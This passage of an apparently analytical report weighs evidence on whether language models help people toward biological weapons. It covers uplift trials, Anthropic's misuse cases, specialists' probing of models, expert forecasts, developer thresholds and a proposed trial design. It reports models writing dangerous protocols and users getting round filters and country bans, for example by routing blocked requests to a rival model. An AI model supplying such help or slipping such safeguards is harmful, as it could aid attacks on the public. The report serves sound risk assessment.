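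Using the last attempt can also misidentify why someone failed. A participant might start with the right components, spoil the sample through clumsiness, conclude that the components were wrong and switch to others. The recount would class that person as having a wrong plan, although the original mistake was in the lab work. The opposite error can occur when someone finds the right plan in the final week and has no time left to practise.

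A wrong plan also doesn't prove that the model gave wrong advice, since the participant might have ignored a correct answer or never asked. The conversations support the view that the models were often at fault, and the original researchers had already found that models frequently recommended incorrect materials. But Rodriguez and colleagues chose this step partly because they expected a model to get it right when given enough information, which makes it a favourable place to look for failures that a better model would fix.

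The biggest gap in the argument is that the recount covers only the 77 people with models, not the internet group. Under the original scoring, which was too generous, the two groups asked for the right materials at similar rates. If the internet group made just as many planning mistakes, the recount explains why the task was hard for everybody but not why models failed to help. If it made fewer, the models' advice may have made people do worse, which would fit the internet group's slightly higher success rate. Only the same count for both groups could show which explanation is right.

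The recount weakens the claim that practical skill was the main barrier, at least for joining DNA. It gives much less support to the claim that models would have helped a lot if their answers had been correct.

### A pilot with a research agent

A smaller study at the US government's Los Alamos National Laboratory came closer to testing a model that reads sources. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) recruited ten employees with no laboratory experience. All ten could use the internet, and five also had OpenAI's o1 model, which the researchers encouraged them to use in its "deep research" mode. The task was to make harmless bacteria produce a protein, in three stages over about three days, with two attempts allowed.

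| Outcome | With the model | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Finished on the first attempt | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Finished within two attempts | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Laboratory analysis confirmed the protein | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 |

These results favour the models but are very weak evidence. Even the largest gap, on the first attempt, would arise by chance about a quarter of the time if the model made no difference. Experts also helped anyone who got stuck, sometimes by suggesting how to word a prompt, so the scores partly reflect their help. Romero-Severson and colleagues concede that the task was too easy to separate the groups well.

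Their observations are more useful than the scores. In early tryouts, volunteers using a version of ChatGPT with vision and voice repeatedly got instructions to press a red button on equipment that had none. Deep research mode seemed to solve that problem, but participants complained that its answers were too detailed and that sifting through them slowed the experiments down. The agent had gathered the information but only partly distilled it, because readers of a long, well-sourced report still have to find the few lines that matter at the bench.

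The volunteers also found spoken and visual help distracting and went back to text. This is consistent with the preference for YouTube in the larger trial, because watching a demonstration is different from having a program interrupt you while you work.

### What participants gave the models

Neither trial compared a model given papers with the same model without them. In the Los Alamos trial, the agent could find sources itself, but the control group could also read articles and suppliers' instructions. The researchers didn't measure how many sources anyone used.

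In the Active Site trial, participants sent an average of 23 prompts a day. The researchers found that 40% of the model group never uploaded an image, although their image data left out Claude. They report no equivalent figure for papers or other documents, but the introductory training covered giving documents to a model, so participants knew they could.

The heaviest user used about 1.4 million tokens in eight weeks, and some people used almost none. If these counts include the documents people supplied, the heaviest user could have loaded at most 140 papers of ordinary length, once each, with no tokens left for conversation. If they cover only the chat text, they don't show how many documents people supplied. Either way, people who used more tokens per session were not clearly more successful at growing cells.

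Loading many papers also probably would not have helped much in 2025. Google's Gemini 2.5 models accounted for about a third of the tokens in the trial, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did poorly even on SciTrek's smaller collections of papers.

The DNA task did depend on supplied information, but of a different kind. Participants received files describing the available components and the products they had to make, and could make the right choice by comparing them, without searching the literature. A model given the complete files could do the same, while one given only a vague description had to guess. Rodriguez and colleagues found that mid-2025 models handled low-quality prompts much worse than later models do, which suggests that some of the bad advice came from poor questions. For this task, properly supplying the model with a few relevant files would probably have helped more than giving it 300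 papers.

### Better advice from newer models

Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that mattered most in the trial, and they conclude that a new trial could find a larger benefit. This is plausible, especially because better handling of poor prompts should help novices more than experts.

But a correct answer to an old question doesn't mean the person who asked it would have succeeded. Suppose a beginner restoring an antique radio asked a 2025 model which valve to buy, and it named the wrong one, but a newer model given the same question names the right one. The beginner would still have to believe the answer, fit the valve and notice if something else was broken. The rest of the old conversation is no longer a fair test either, because the beginner would have asked different questions after a different first answer.

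As a rough estimate from the earlier figures, the model group's success rate on the DNA task might have been 32% if everyone had had a correct plan, or 24% if the people who had planned badly were also half as good at the bench. If, in addition, only half of those people had followed the correct advice, the rate would have been about 20%, compared with 18% in the internet group. The benefit of better advice could therefore be large or barely noticeable, depending on how people respond to it.

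No hands-on trial with 2026 models seems to have appeared by early November 2026, when Rodriguez and colleagues still described such trials as future work. One of the Active Site trial's authors, writing for METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, explains why these trials are slow to appear. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, and four new frontier models came out while it was running. He considers the shortage of skilled staff a bigger obstacle than the money.

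He also thinks it is unclear whether such trials overstate or understate the effect of models in real use. They may understate it because many participants may have been slow to learn to use the models well, though he says it would take more data to know. Other companies may also later build tools that make the same models more useful. But the trial may have overstated the effect, because Active Site supplied the laboratory and materials and let people practise the tasks separately. Someone working alone would have to arrange the laboratory and materials and then join the steps together.

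So far, the evidence on 2026 models in the laboratory comes from tests without novices. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduces 100 tasks in which agents interpret raw experimental data. It uses raw data because tests built on images chosen for publication may leave out the failures and ambiguity of ordinary work. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra improves on GPT-5.6 Sol, but that models still fall short in some areas.

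Reilly, Damon and McKinnon's *LabBench* (2026), which is unrelated to LAB-Bench, tests a skill closer to the one that novices lack. Their company, Gamow Labs, took 20 decisions from real laboratory records, gave agents everything the laboratory had known at the time, and asked what to do next. GPT-6 Astra met 40.8% of the marking criteria and Claude Opus 5.5 met 40.5%. The criteria follow what the laboratory decided, so an agent could lose marks for a different but sensible choice. The agents also had to make research decisions, which is harder than following an established procedure.

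The agents interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one, even with the records available to them. One-sentence hints showed that they often had the necessary knowledge. An experienced scientist could supply such a hint without thinking about it, but a novice whose experiment has just failed usually couldn't.

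## Records of real use and the judgement of experts

Trials measure what volunteers do with a task that researchers set. AI companies see what their customers ask for on their own, and some records of these requests became public in 2026. The records cover real use, but nobody collected them to answer a research question.

### Five cases at Anthropic

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers accounts the company shut down between December 2025 and August 2026. Five of the cases concern biology.

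| Users | Help they wanted | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| An unofficial platform serving dozens of life scientists, some with military ties | A grant application for work that could make a virus more harmful, and later the editing of research write-ups | Anthropic's filter blocked the application and the company banned the accounts, but the operator was back within days |
| A researcher studying a virus with pandemic potential | Planning experiments, analysing data and editing, over several weeks and thousands of messages | Filters confined the work to two of Anthropic's weakest models |
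| A customer of a reseller | A complete grant application on how certain viruses evade the immune system | Claude Opus 5 drafted it in about an hour, and the filter did not block it |
| A researcher in a state-supported programme | A catalogue of natural toxins, and software to design new ones, with medical aims | Largely unblocked until Anthropic banned the account |
| A researcher in a national programme | Redesigning toxins by computer, and writing progress reports | Largely unblocked until Anthropic banned the account |

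These people were all working scientists who could already read the literature of their field, and all had got round Anthropic's ban on use from certain countries. The cases therefore fit the worry about skilled users better than the one about amateurs. That may partly reflect where Anthropic looked and how it designed its filters, which are meant mainly to stop novices from getting help with known weapons.

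Anthropic barely mentions Claude reading large numbers of documents. The researcher who spent weeks with the model used Claude's "knowledge of the scientific literature", which sounds more like what it learned in training than uploaded papers. The toxin catalogue must have required collecting scattered data, but Anthropic doesn't say whether the data came from articles or ready-made databases. In a separate check of 30 days of activity linked to hostile states' institutions, Anthropic found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Claude's help in the more worrying ones ranged from "document curation", which Anthropic doesn't describe further, to real research assistance.

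The clearest example of gathering scattered public information is in the same report's section on conventional weapons. A user who claimed to lead a three-person team of defence writers spent dozens of sessions collecting published information about a foreign weapon and the companies that supply its parts. The user drew on more than a dozen public and commercial databases, ranked the sources by credibility, and had Claude draft briefings for senior officials, including one of 23 pages. These tasks make up most of the work of assembling scattered information, but the user was a professional analyst whose job already involved this work. Claude presumably made it faster, but Anthropic doesn't estimate the hours saved.

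Anthropic does estimate how much it helped the virus researcher, calling the assistance "primarily clerical", but the tasks it lists include study design and ideas for studies, which most scientists wouldn't call clerical. It doesn't say whether the grant application written in an hour was any good, and a proposal still leaves the research itself to be done.

### What Anthropic knows about intent

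Anthropic says it does not claim the scientists meant harm. The company found no concrete case of a scientist attempting something outright nefarious, and the work may have overlapped with research on vaccines and treatments, according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says It Blocked State-Linked Scientists From Using Claude For Bioweapons Research*. The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* reports that the company withheld the researchers' names partly because it was unsure of their aims. Engadget's *Anthropic caught scientists using Claude to further biological weapon research* quotes Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, calling it "an incredibly nuanced situation".

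Anthropic still had reasons for suspicion. The blocked grant application came from apparently civilian researchers but placed the work at a military institute. The last researcher in the table asked Claude to keep the identity of the proteins vague in official reports. Anthropic adds that sophisticated actors hide their purpose, and that most scientists in the Soviet weapons programme believed their work was basic or defensive research. This is true, but it also means innocent work and well-concealed work look the same, so the absence of stated intent is weak evidence either way.

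The users had clearly broken the rules on location, which was the stated reason for the bans in the two toxin cases. Anthropic also concludes from the cases that companies should offer advanced biology only to verified users and keep enough data to detect misuse. That may well be right, but holding this view gives the company a reason to choose cases that support it. Anthropic is restrained in its summary, treating the cases as evidence that state-linked scientists want these models, but not that Claude is bringing a biological attack closer.

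### ChatGPT conversations and criminal cases

In July 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that hundreds of ChatGPT users had asked how to make poisons or biological weapons. OpenAI told the newspaper that most of these queries concerned poisons (Pearl, 2026, *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons*). Specialists in biology and terrorism later reviewed the exchanges and judged some answers accurate enough to be deadly. The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes* reports that employees thought a high-school biology student could follow some of the instructions.

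OpenAI suspended the accounts but did not notify the authorities. No US law required it to, and the company says it refers cases to the police when it considers the danger credible. According to Herald Business, a spokesperson said the company's safety measures had become "significantly stronger".

ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, so a few hundred people is roughly one in a million. Nobody knows how many of them were serious. According to the Romanian article *ChatGPT, în centrul unui scandal uriaș*, one user mentioned wanting to kill their parents, but the *Journal* found it unclear whether such conversations were real attempts or tests of what the system would say. The secondary accounts give different dates for the conversations, from the summer of 2025 to early 2026. All of them describe people asking questions and getting answers, and none mentions anyone supplying documents.

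Criminal cases give better evidence of intent, but very little about what the model added. In India, police arrested a doctor whom they accused of preparing a toxin for an attack on behalf of Islamic State. In The New York Times' *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (2026), a lead investigator said that the man had consulted ChatGPT and AI-powered Google searches. Hindustan Times' *NIA files charge sheet in mass poisoning conspiracy case* reports that prosecutors have since charged him and two others, and allege that he turned his home into a secret laboratory. The article doesn't mention AI. IBTimes UK's *Bio-Terror Alert* notes that no court has tested the allegations. The claim about ChatGPT therefore rests on one investigator, and OpenAI replied that the man had looked for information already available online. He was also a trained doctor, so it would be hard to say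 what he learned that he would not have learned without a model.

A case in the United States is better documented but does not involve biology. In a June 2025 court filing, federal investigators stated that the man who bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, had used an AI chat program to research explosives. This establishes that an attacker consulted a model, but not that he needed its help.

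Pearl makes the same point about members of the armed group Boko Haram, who reportedly asked a chatbot how to adapt their motorcycles for an attack. A good book on motorcycles would probably have helped them too.

### What specialists got the models to write

The transcripts that The New York Times described in April 2026 are a different kind of evidence, because they came from scientists probing the models. The scientists, some of whom had done paid work for AI companies, shared more than a dozen conversations in which models explained how to obtain materials, make weapons and use them.

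David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford University, tested an unreleased model for its developer and was disturbed enough to go for a walk. He said the model answered "questions that I hadn't thought to ask it". This matters for access because novices often don't know what to ask, and search engines do little to help with that. But Relman asked a specialist's questions, and vaguer ones might have produced less unrequested information.

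In the example closest to reading a body of literature, a scientist in the American Midwest asked Google's Deep Research agent for a complete protocol for making a dangerous virus and received 8,000 words. He thought the answer contained errors but could still have significantly helped a malicious person. The newspaper doesn't report how many sources the agent read, or whether the same model would have written much the same answer without them.

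Seven outside specialists reviewed the transcripts. Moritz Hanke of Johns Hopkins University found some of the proposed strategies realistic. Jens Kuhn, a bioweapons expert, thought the logistical advice could help skilled biologists refine a plan, since they often struggle more with turning a virus into a weapon than with making it. Gustavo Palacios, a virologist at Mount Sinai in New York, compared a virus to a fine Swiss watch and doubted that an amateur could take one apart and reassemble it. He too was more concerned about experienced users.

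Google replied that its biologists had judged that the Gemini conversations, which came from an older model, contained public information and were not harmful. It added that its newest models would refuse the more serious requests. OpenAI said that one of the ChatGPT examples did not meaningfully increase anyone's ability to cause harm. Alexandra Sanderford of Anthropic said there was an "enormous difference" between plausible text and what a person would need to act.

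Replying that the information was public is a good answer only where the combination was public too, and the companies didn't publish anything that would let outsiders check whether it was.

Sanderford's reply is stronger. In Anthropic's trial, even biologists using a leading model never produced a protocol free of critical errors. The specialists who read the transcripts could recognise good advice, but they could also fill gaps without noticing, so an answer that seems usable to a virologist may not be usable by anyone else. The reply can't cover every case, though, because the *Journal*'s reviewers considered some of the answers accurate, not merely plausible.

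The newspaper is suing OpenAI over copyright, and Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who supplied several of the transcripts, has campaigned for years for tighter control of biological information. These facts don't make the transcripts less genuine, but the transcripts are of conversations that alarmed people, not a random sample.

### People missing from the records

Suppose the guards at a botanical garden catch 40 visitors picking roses in a year. The number who actually picked roses is

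pickers = genuine cases caught ÷ share of pickers caught.

If all 40 people caught were really picking roses, there were 50 pickers in total if the guards catch 80% of them, and 800 if the guards catch 5%. If 30 of the 40 were staff pruning the bushes, there could have been as few as 12 pickers. None of these figures shows how many pickers would otherwise have bought roses at the shop across the road.

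The company records have all of these problems. OpenAI's few hundred users include an unknown number of people without serious intent, such as testers, novelists and teenagers. Nobody has published the share of serious attempts that the companies detect. The companies do not keep every conversation, and they can't see what people do with open models on their own computers. Someone banned by one company can also go to another. The unofficial platform's customers in effect did this when the platform began sending blocked requests to a rival's model.

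Misuse is probably harder to detect when someone asks a model to read documents than when they ask it questions. Unlike a request for weapon instructions, a request to summarise 40 articles and list where they disagree looks like a doctoral student's work, and the alarming part may be in the articles rather than the request. Anthropic describes a similar difficulty in a case about buying equipment, where each message was mundane and only the whole pattern was suspicious. The near-absence of document synthesis from the biology cases is therefore weak evidence that it doesn't happen.

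The records also can't provide a comparison with the internet alone, because nobody knows what the same person would have done without the model. Investigators can only guess from the person's training and from what was easy to find at the time. That guess is fairly reliable for the defence writer but close to useless for an anonymous ChatGPT user.

### Surveys and forecasts

Since neither the trials nor the records measure the danger of an actual attack, some researchers have asked experts to estimate it. The most careful attempt is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), which surveyed 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 forecasters with strong track records. They estimated the yearly chance that humans would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 people, deliberately or by accident, and how that chance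 would change if models reached certain abilities.

The median specialist put the chance at 0.3% a year, or 1.5% if a model could match a top team of virologists on SecureBio's troubleshooting test. Those figures correspond to about 3% and 14% over ten years. With compulsory screening of orders for synthetic DNA and stronger safeguards on models, the median estimate fell back to 0.4% a year.

Most of the specialists expected models to reach that level only after 2030, but SecureBio's tests suggested that OpenAI's o3 had already reached it by the spring of 2025. This doesn't mean the risk is now 1.5%, because specialists who expected that score to take another five years probably imagined a model that was also much more useful in other ways. They also gave their answers before the Active Site trial, in which novices with models of similar ability did no better at the core laboratory tasks.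 Some of them might now lower the 1.5%, and others might raise it because they had underestimated the pace of progress. The estimates concern an event with almost no precedents, so nobody can check whether even the original 0.3% was reasonable. The troubleshooting test supplies no documents, so the fivefold increase isn't specifically tied to models' ability to read literature.

In a newer and larger survey, the Institute for Security and Technology, an American research group, put a less precise question to more than 100 national security experts. Bettelheim and Owens (2026), in *How AI makes biological research more dangerous*, report that 70% believed AI meaningfully increases the risk of someone developing a biological weapon, or will within two to three years. Because the figure combines the two views, it doesn't show how many experts think AI increases the risk now. It also doesn't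 show how large an increase they expect, since someone who expects the risk to rise by a tenth and someone who expects it to rise tenfold could both answer yes.

These respondents thought the main danger was a lower barrier for less skilled actors and states. Most of the biosecurity experts who spoke to Transformer were more worried about sophisticated actors, as were Palacios and Kuhn. The difference may come from profession, since people who have worked with viruses tend to have a clear idea of what goes wrong in the lab.

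The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio with more than 100 contributors, gives no such number. It notes that several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out the models helping novices develop biological weapons. It also concludes that it is difficult to tell how much practical obstacles still hold people back. This is a cautious position for a document that has to represent experts from many countries, and the laboratory evidence hasn't yet made it out of date.

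### How a sceptical review has aged

*The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, which first appeared in late 2024, concluded that the available evidence did not support popular fears. Peppin and colleagues tabulated four studies. In one, small groups of students without scientific training used chatbots to plan an attack. The researchers concluded that models would make dangerous agents widely accessible, but they had not compared the chatbots with the internet. Two others were the RAND and OpenAI trials. In the fourth, Anthropic reported "minor uplift" from Claude 3 but did not give enough detail to tell whether it was significant.

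Peppin and colleagues' empirical claim no longer holds for written work. The 2026 trial with novices and Anthropic's trials with biologists both found clear gains over the internet alone. Peppin and colleagues had noted that more capable models might change their conclusion, so the later results date their summary more than they refute it.

Their argument about the later stages has held up better. They pointed out that access to information is only an early step in causing harm, and that no study had connected it to the later steps. The Active Site trial has since tested part of that connection, but they still seem right to ask for evidence about every step.

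The review also recommended paying more attention to models built specifically for biology than to general chatbots. This recommendation is harder to judge. Bettelheim and Owens report that a Stanford team used specialised AI to design a synthetic virus, which supports it, but general models have since become good enough at biology for their developers to restrict them. Four of the review's 13 authors worked for AI companies, Cohere and Mistral. Another author, Stephen Casper, later co-wrote *Deep Ignorance*, so at least one of the sceptics thought the risk worth building safeguards against.

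### Developers' thresholds

AI companies publish levels of capability at which they promise stricter protections. They generally act when they can no longer prove that a model isn't dangerous, so their decision is a precaution and doesn't show that the model has caused harm. News reports often mistake a model's arrival at such a level for proof that it is dangerous.

According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI executives expected in June 2025 that some successors of o3 would reach the company's "high" level for biology, and the company feared that without protections these models could help people with little scientific knowledge create weapons. A month later, OpenAI began treating its ChatGPT agent as having reached that level. The company said it was taking precautions although it had no definitive evidence that the agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm.

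Anthropic assesses the risk separately for people with basic scientific training and for sophisticated users. In May 2025 it gave Claude Opus 4 stricter protections because it could not rule out that the model would help the first group. It describes Opus 4 as well below the point where it could meaningfully help the second. For its current models, the company writes that the evidence on sophisticated users "is no longer certain", and that it therefore restricted a wide range of biology questions on Claude Fable 5 "out of an abundance of caution".

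Such decisions also involve trade-offs and judgement. Sanderford told The New York Times that Anthropic accepts refusing some harmless questions. According to The Decoder's summary of the *Journal*'s reporting, OpenAI staff rated GPT-5 as high-risk in the summer of 2025, and the company lowered the rating that autumn although employees were still finding problematic answers. Executives reportedly also warned against refusing too often, because this would obstruct health researchers. If the account is accurate, the rating changed within months without any known change in how much harm the model was doing.

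The thresholds are based on what a person could do with a model's help, regardless of whether the model learned the relevant facts in training or found them in an uploaded paper. A developer's decision to restrict a model therefore can't show that long-context reading made it more dangerous.

These decisions also affect the records of later use. The scientist who spent weeks planning virus experiments with Claude used weak models because the filters blocked the strong ones. Anthropic's estimate of how much Claude helped is low partly because of the company's own restrictions, so it is a poor guide to what the same scientist could have done with an unrestricted Opus 5 and a folder of papers.

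## How to measure the change in effort

Company thresholds and customer records can't show how much work a model saves, and few of the trials timed the work. Researchers could design a trial to measure the savings, but the result would depend heavily on what they chose to count.

### What to count

Suppose researchers ask beginners to dye wool blue with the plant woad. The methods are scattered over old dyers' manuals, chemistry journals and craft newsletters, and they contradict each other. A cloth passes if, after three washes, researchers measure at least a set depth of blue with a colour meter. In this invented study, 100 beginners have a search engine and another 100 have a search engine and a language model.

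| Outcome | Search only | Search and a model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written questions answered correctly | 12% | 48% | 4 times as many |
| People with a workable plan | 40 | 60 | 1.5 times as many |
| Average hours to a workable plan | 34 | 22 | 35% fewer |
| People whose cloth passed | 10 | 12 | 1.2 times as many |
| Materials and model fees per passing cloth | $3,000 | $2,667 | 11% less |

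The hours count anyone who never produced a workable plan as taking the full 40 allowed.

Accuracy rises fourfold because each question requires only one fact, which the model can often supply. A workable plan requires all the essential facts, so the gain there is smaller. The gain in successful dyeing is smaller still. In the search group, 10 of the 40 people with a workable plan dyed a passing cloth. With the model, 20 more people had a workable plan, but they were less able on the whole, and only two of them succeeded. A report on these results could therefore truthfully claim a fourfold gain in accuracy or no significant difference in successful dyeing.

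The two best-known trials measured different outcomes, so their results are compatible. Zhang and colleagues measured accuracy and found a large gain, while *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* used completion as its main outcome and found no gain.

A sixth outcome, the least training with which people succeed, is missing from the table because everyone in the example is a beginner. To measure it, researchers would recruit people with anything from no dyeing classes to 100 hours of them. If ten hours of classes raise the log-odds of success by b, and the model raises them by m, then

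value of the model in hours of training = 10 × m / b.

An increase from 10% to 12% adds about 0.2 to the log-odds. If ten hours of classes add 0.4, the model is worth five hours. Of the six outcomes, this is the closest to the security question of how many more people could do the work, but it is expensive because it requires participants at every level.

The largest planning trial so far held training nearly constant instead. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, by staff at Amazon and the firm Nemesys Insights, describes 527 participants who planned four types of attack. For three of the types, participants had to have taken at least one relevant college course but not finished a degree in the field. One group planned without a model, another used one from the start, and a third planned without it on the first day and revised with it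 on the second. This design separates help with writing a plan from help with improving one, and for at least one type of attack the two effects had opposite signs. But no group spent a second day revising without the model, so extra time may account for some of the third group's improvement.

The trial also found that good instructions did not always come with better plans. Experts rated between 19% and 69% of the sampled model-assisted work as expert-level, depending on the type of attack, but the plans met the team's test for a material gain in only one type. To pass, a gain had to be statistically significant and cover at least a tenth of the scale, for both writing and revising. Setting a minimum size in advance is sensible, but this one is poorly suited to rare outcomes. A rise from 6.6% to 13.2% would fail the test even though it doubles the success rate, because it covers less than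 a tenth of the scale.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a set of 33 recommendations drawn from medicine, psychology and other fields, advises choosing one primary outcome before the trial begins. For the effort of gathering published knowledge, the best choice is probably the time taken to produce a workable plan. Accuracy can rise without saving any time, and completion depends on bench work as well as reading. Timing participants also measures effort directly, whereas SciHazard had a language model estimate how hard an answer would be to put together. Since beginners can't tell when their plan is good enough, the researchers would collect drafts at fixed intervals and have experts grade them afterwards. Zhang and colleagues already gathered participants' best guesses this way.

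### Four groups

None of the trials compared people using a model and a collection of documents with people using the same model without the collection. The following design, which nobody has run, would make that comparison. Researchers assemble a collection on woad dyeing and randomly assign beginners to four groups. The results are again invented, and the first two rows repeat the earlier ones.

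| What people have | Workable plan | Average hours to a plan | Passing cloth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search only | 40% | 34 | 10% |
| Search and a model | 60% | 22 | 12% |
| Search, the same model and the collection | 70% | 16 | 13% |
| Search and an expert review of the collection | 80% | 14 | 14% |

Adding the model to the search engine saves 12 hours. The model has no documents at this stage, so the saving comes from what it learned in training and its ability to explain. Adding the collection saves another six hours, which is the gain from reading. A trial that compared only the first and third rows would find an 18-hour saving but couldn't show how much of it came from reading.

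Comparing the expert review with search alone tests whether scattered knowledge is an obstacle. In this example, the review saves 20 hours, so gathering the knowledge is a large part of the desk work. But it adds only four passing cloths per hundred people, because most people still fail when working at the pot. If the review had made no difference to the plans either, there would be little reason to worry about how well models extract knowledge from the literature.

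Comparing the review with the model that has the collection gives only a rough idea of how far the model falls short of experts, because the model, unlike a written review, can answer follow-up questions.

The design does not separate the benefit of the model's reading from the benefit of the researchers' choice of documents, because people with the collection get both. A fifth group, with the collection but no model, would separate the two and is worth adding if there is money for it.

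Results also depend on what the participants and models can access. In one of Zhang and colleagues' tasks, participants received the key paper but the models did not, so the result is weak evidence of how well a model uses a paper it has. In the woad trial, the researchers would load the documents into the model themselves. They would also switch off the model's web search in both model groups, since otherwise the model without the collection might find much of it online. The guidelines recommend giving every group the same interface, with the AI features disabled for the control group, so that any advantage from a better screen layout isn't credited to the model.

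Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 people who had run such trials and found that the resources available to control groups varied widely, from basic web search to human experts. One interviewee pointed out that the control group always has some technology, so the measured effect is relative to that technology.

### Ten, fifty and two hundred documents

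The researchers can then vary the size of the collection. If each document is 10,000 tokens long, collections of 10, 50 and 200 documents contain 100,000, 500,000 and two million tokens. The two smaller collections fit in a one-million-token window, but the largest needs retrieval or staged summaries. All three include the same ten core documents, which together contain every essential fact. The added documents are real papers on woad that are older, vaguer or wrong. If they were better than the core documents, a change in the results might only reflect their quality, rather than the size of the collection.

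The two groups that never see the collection don't need repeating at each size, so the whole trial has eight groups rather than twelve.

| Documents | Time for a person to read them | Workable plan, model with collection | Gain over the model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 hours | 76% | 16 points |
| 50 | 31 hours | 70% | 10 points |
| 200 | 125 hours | 62% | 2 points |

The reading times assume 7,500 words per document and 200 words per minute, and the other figures are invented. In this example, the model helps most with a collection that a determined beginner could read in a day, and hardly at all with one that would take weeks. A gain that stayed near 16 points with 200 documents would be strong evidence that long-context reading removes a real obstacle.

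The experts' hours are also worth recording, because they measure how much effort skilled people need to assemble the information. For example, the experts might need 15 hours to review 10 documents and 200 hours to review 200.

According to the guidelines, a trial needs about four times as many people to test whether an effect changes with conditions as to test whether the effect exists. Most teams would therefore have to choose one size for the main result and treat the trend across sizes as preliminary.

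### Separating reading from memory

If the model already knows everything in the collection, adding the documents changes nothing, however well the model reads them. The simplest remedy is to use documents written after the model was trained, but new papers mostly repeat old facts, and there won't be 200 new papers on woad within a few months. Older material that was never online, such as a dyeworks' notebooks, may work just as well.

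Another remedy is to alter the documents, as *Learning to Learn from Context* did for its training exercises. In one check, a model answered questions about a well-known technical standard perfectly from memory, but scored nearly zero once the standard was rewritten. Even with rewritten documents, 32.5% of the questions at first failed a comparison of answers with and without the document, so a trial should screen its questions the same way. It should not have a model invent the documents, because the paper found such texts too simple and too alike.

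Altered facts can also make a test underestimate how well a model reads. If the rewritten paper gives 35 °C but the model learned 50 °C in training, it may answer 50 °C. With real papers, what the model learned would usually agree with the text, or at least not contradict it.

Altering the recipe causes more trouble in hands-on work, because a participant whose model repeats the false temperature from the documents will spoil the cloth. The researchers could change only the names of the chemicals, putting the same invented labels on the jars and in the documents. The model would then have to read the collection to learn what "salt K" is for. Alternatively, the researchers could replace the dye pot with a computer simulation in which the altered facts are true.

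People with only a search engine would find nothing about salt K, so the altered version is fair only for comparing the two model groups. Comparing them with the search-only group requires the real names.

### Grading missing and wrong steps

Suppose the graders' checklist for woad has 12 essential conditions. One is to keep air out of the dye bath, because air turns the pigment back into a form that wool can't absorb. But the dyer must beat air into the liquid earlier, when extracting the pigment from the leaves. A model that merges several accounts could easily put the beating at the wrong stage.

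One participant's plan omits the instruction to keep air out of the dye bath, and another's includes whisking the bath, which mixes air in. Both plans get 11 of the 12 conditions right. The first plan sometimes works, because an experienced dyer would keep the air out anyway and a beginner might do so by luck, but the second fails for everyone who follows it.

The graders should therefore mark each condition as right, missing or wrong, and report the counts separately. To combine them, let f be the chance that the reader fills a gap correctly and g the chance that the reader notices and corrects a mistake. With m missing conditions and w wrong ones, a plan works with a probability of roughly

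f^m × g^w.

If a beginner has f = 0.5 and g = 0.1, a plan with two gaps works 25% of the time and a plan with one mistake works 10% of the time. For an expert with f = 0.95 and g = 0.7, the figures are 90% and 70%. A grade therefore needs to specify the reader. The researchers could estimate f and g by giving a sample of the plans to fresh beginners and watching what they do. This would also test whether the graders' verdicts are accurate.

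The Amazon trial scored the accuracy and completeness of each stage separately, on 11-point scales. Two technical experts graded every plan without knowing which group had produced it, and a third also graded it if their marks differed by three points or more. The team then averaged all the marks. Averaging is reasonable when experts differ in taste, but not when one has spotted a fatal mistake that the other missed. The graders should then discuss the plan and agree on a verdict.

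Blinding the graders is hard because a model's prose is often easy to recognise. To hide the style, participants could enter their plans in a fixed form, with boxes for the material, quantity, temperature and time of each step. The guidelines recommend shuffling the plans, using graders who have no other part in the study, and requiring their agreement to exceed 0.70 on a scale where 1 is perfect. At the end, the researchers can check the blinding by asking the graders to guess which plans came from the model groups. The blinding has failed if they guess much better than chance.

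### How many people it takes

In the Active Site trial, 6.6% of the people with only the internet completed the core tasks. Suppose a model doubles that to 13.2%. The number of people needed in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)².

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% in a two-sided test, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With p₁ = 0.066 and p₂ = 0.132,

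n = 7.85 × (0.0616 + 0.1146) / 0.00436 ≈ 320.

A trial with four groups would need about 1,280 people, and the eight-group version about 2,560. The Active Site trial had 153 people and cost $1.9 million. At the same rate per person, a trial with 1,280 people would cost about $16 million, though a woad trial would cost much less than one in a biology laboratory. The studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their interviewees had a median of 110 participants in total.

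The guidelines also advise a stricter test for new claims about AI, with a false-alarm rate of 0.5%. That raises 320 to about 540.

| Difference to detect | People per group, 5% test | People per group, 0.5% test |
|---|---|---|
| Completion rises from 6.6% to 13.2% | 320 | 540 |
| Workable plans rise from 60% to 70% | 350 | 600 |
| A middle step rises from 50% to 68% | 110 | 190 |
| Hours to a workable plan fall from 22 to 16 | 110 | 190 |
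| People finish at twice the rate, and nearly everyone finishes | 35 | 60 |

The first and third rows show the same improvement in the odds, slightly more than a doubling. Detecting it takes a third as many people at a step that half the control group reaches, because when success is rare, most participants have the same result. If 93 of 100 people fail, a pass/fail measure gives almost no information about how close they came. Recording how far each person got recovers some of that information.

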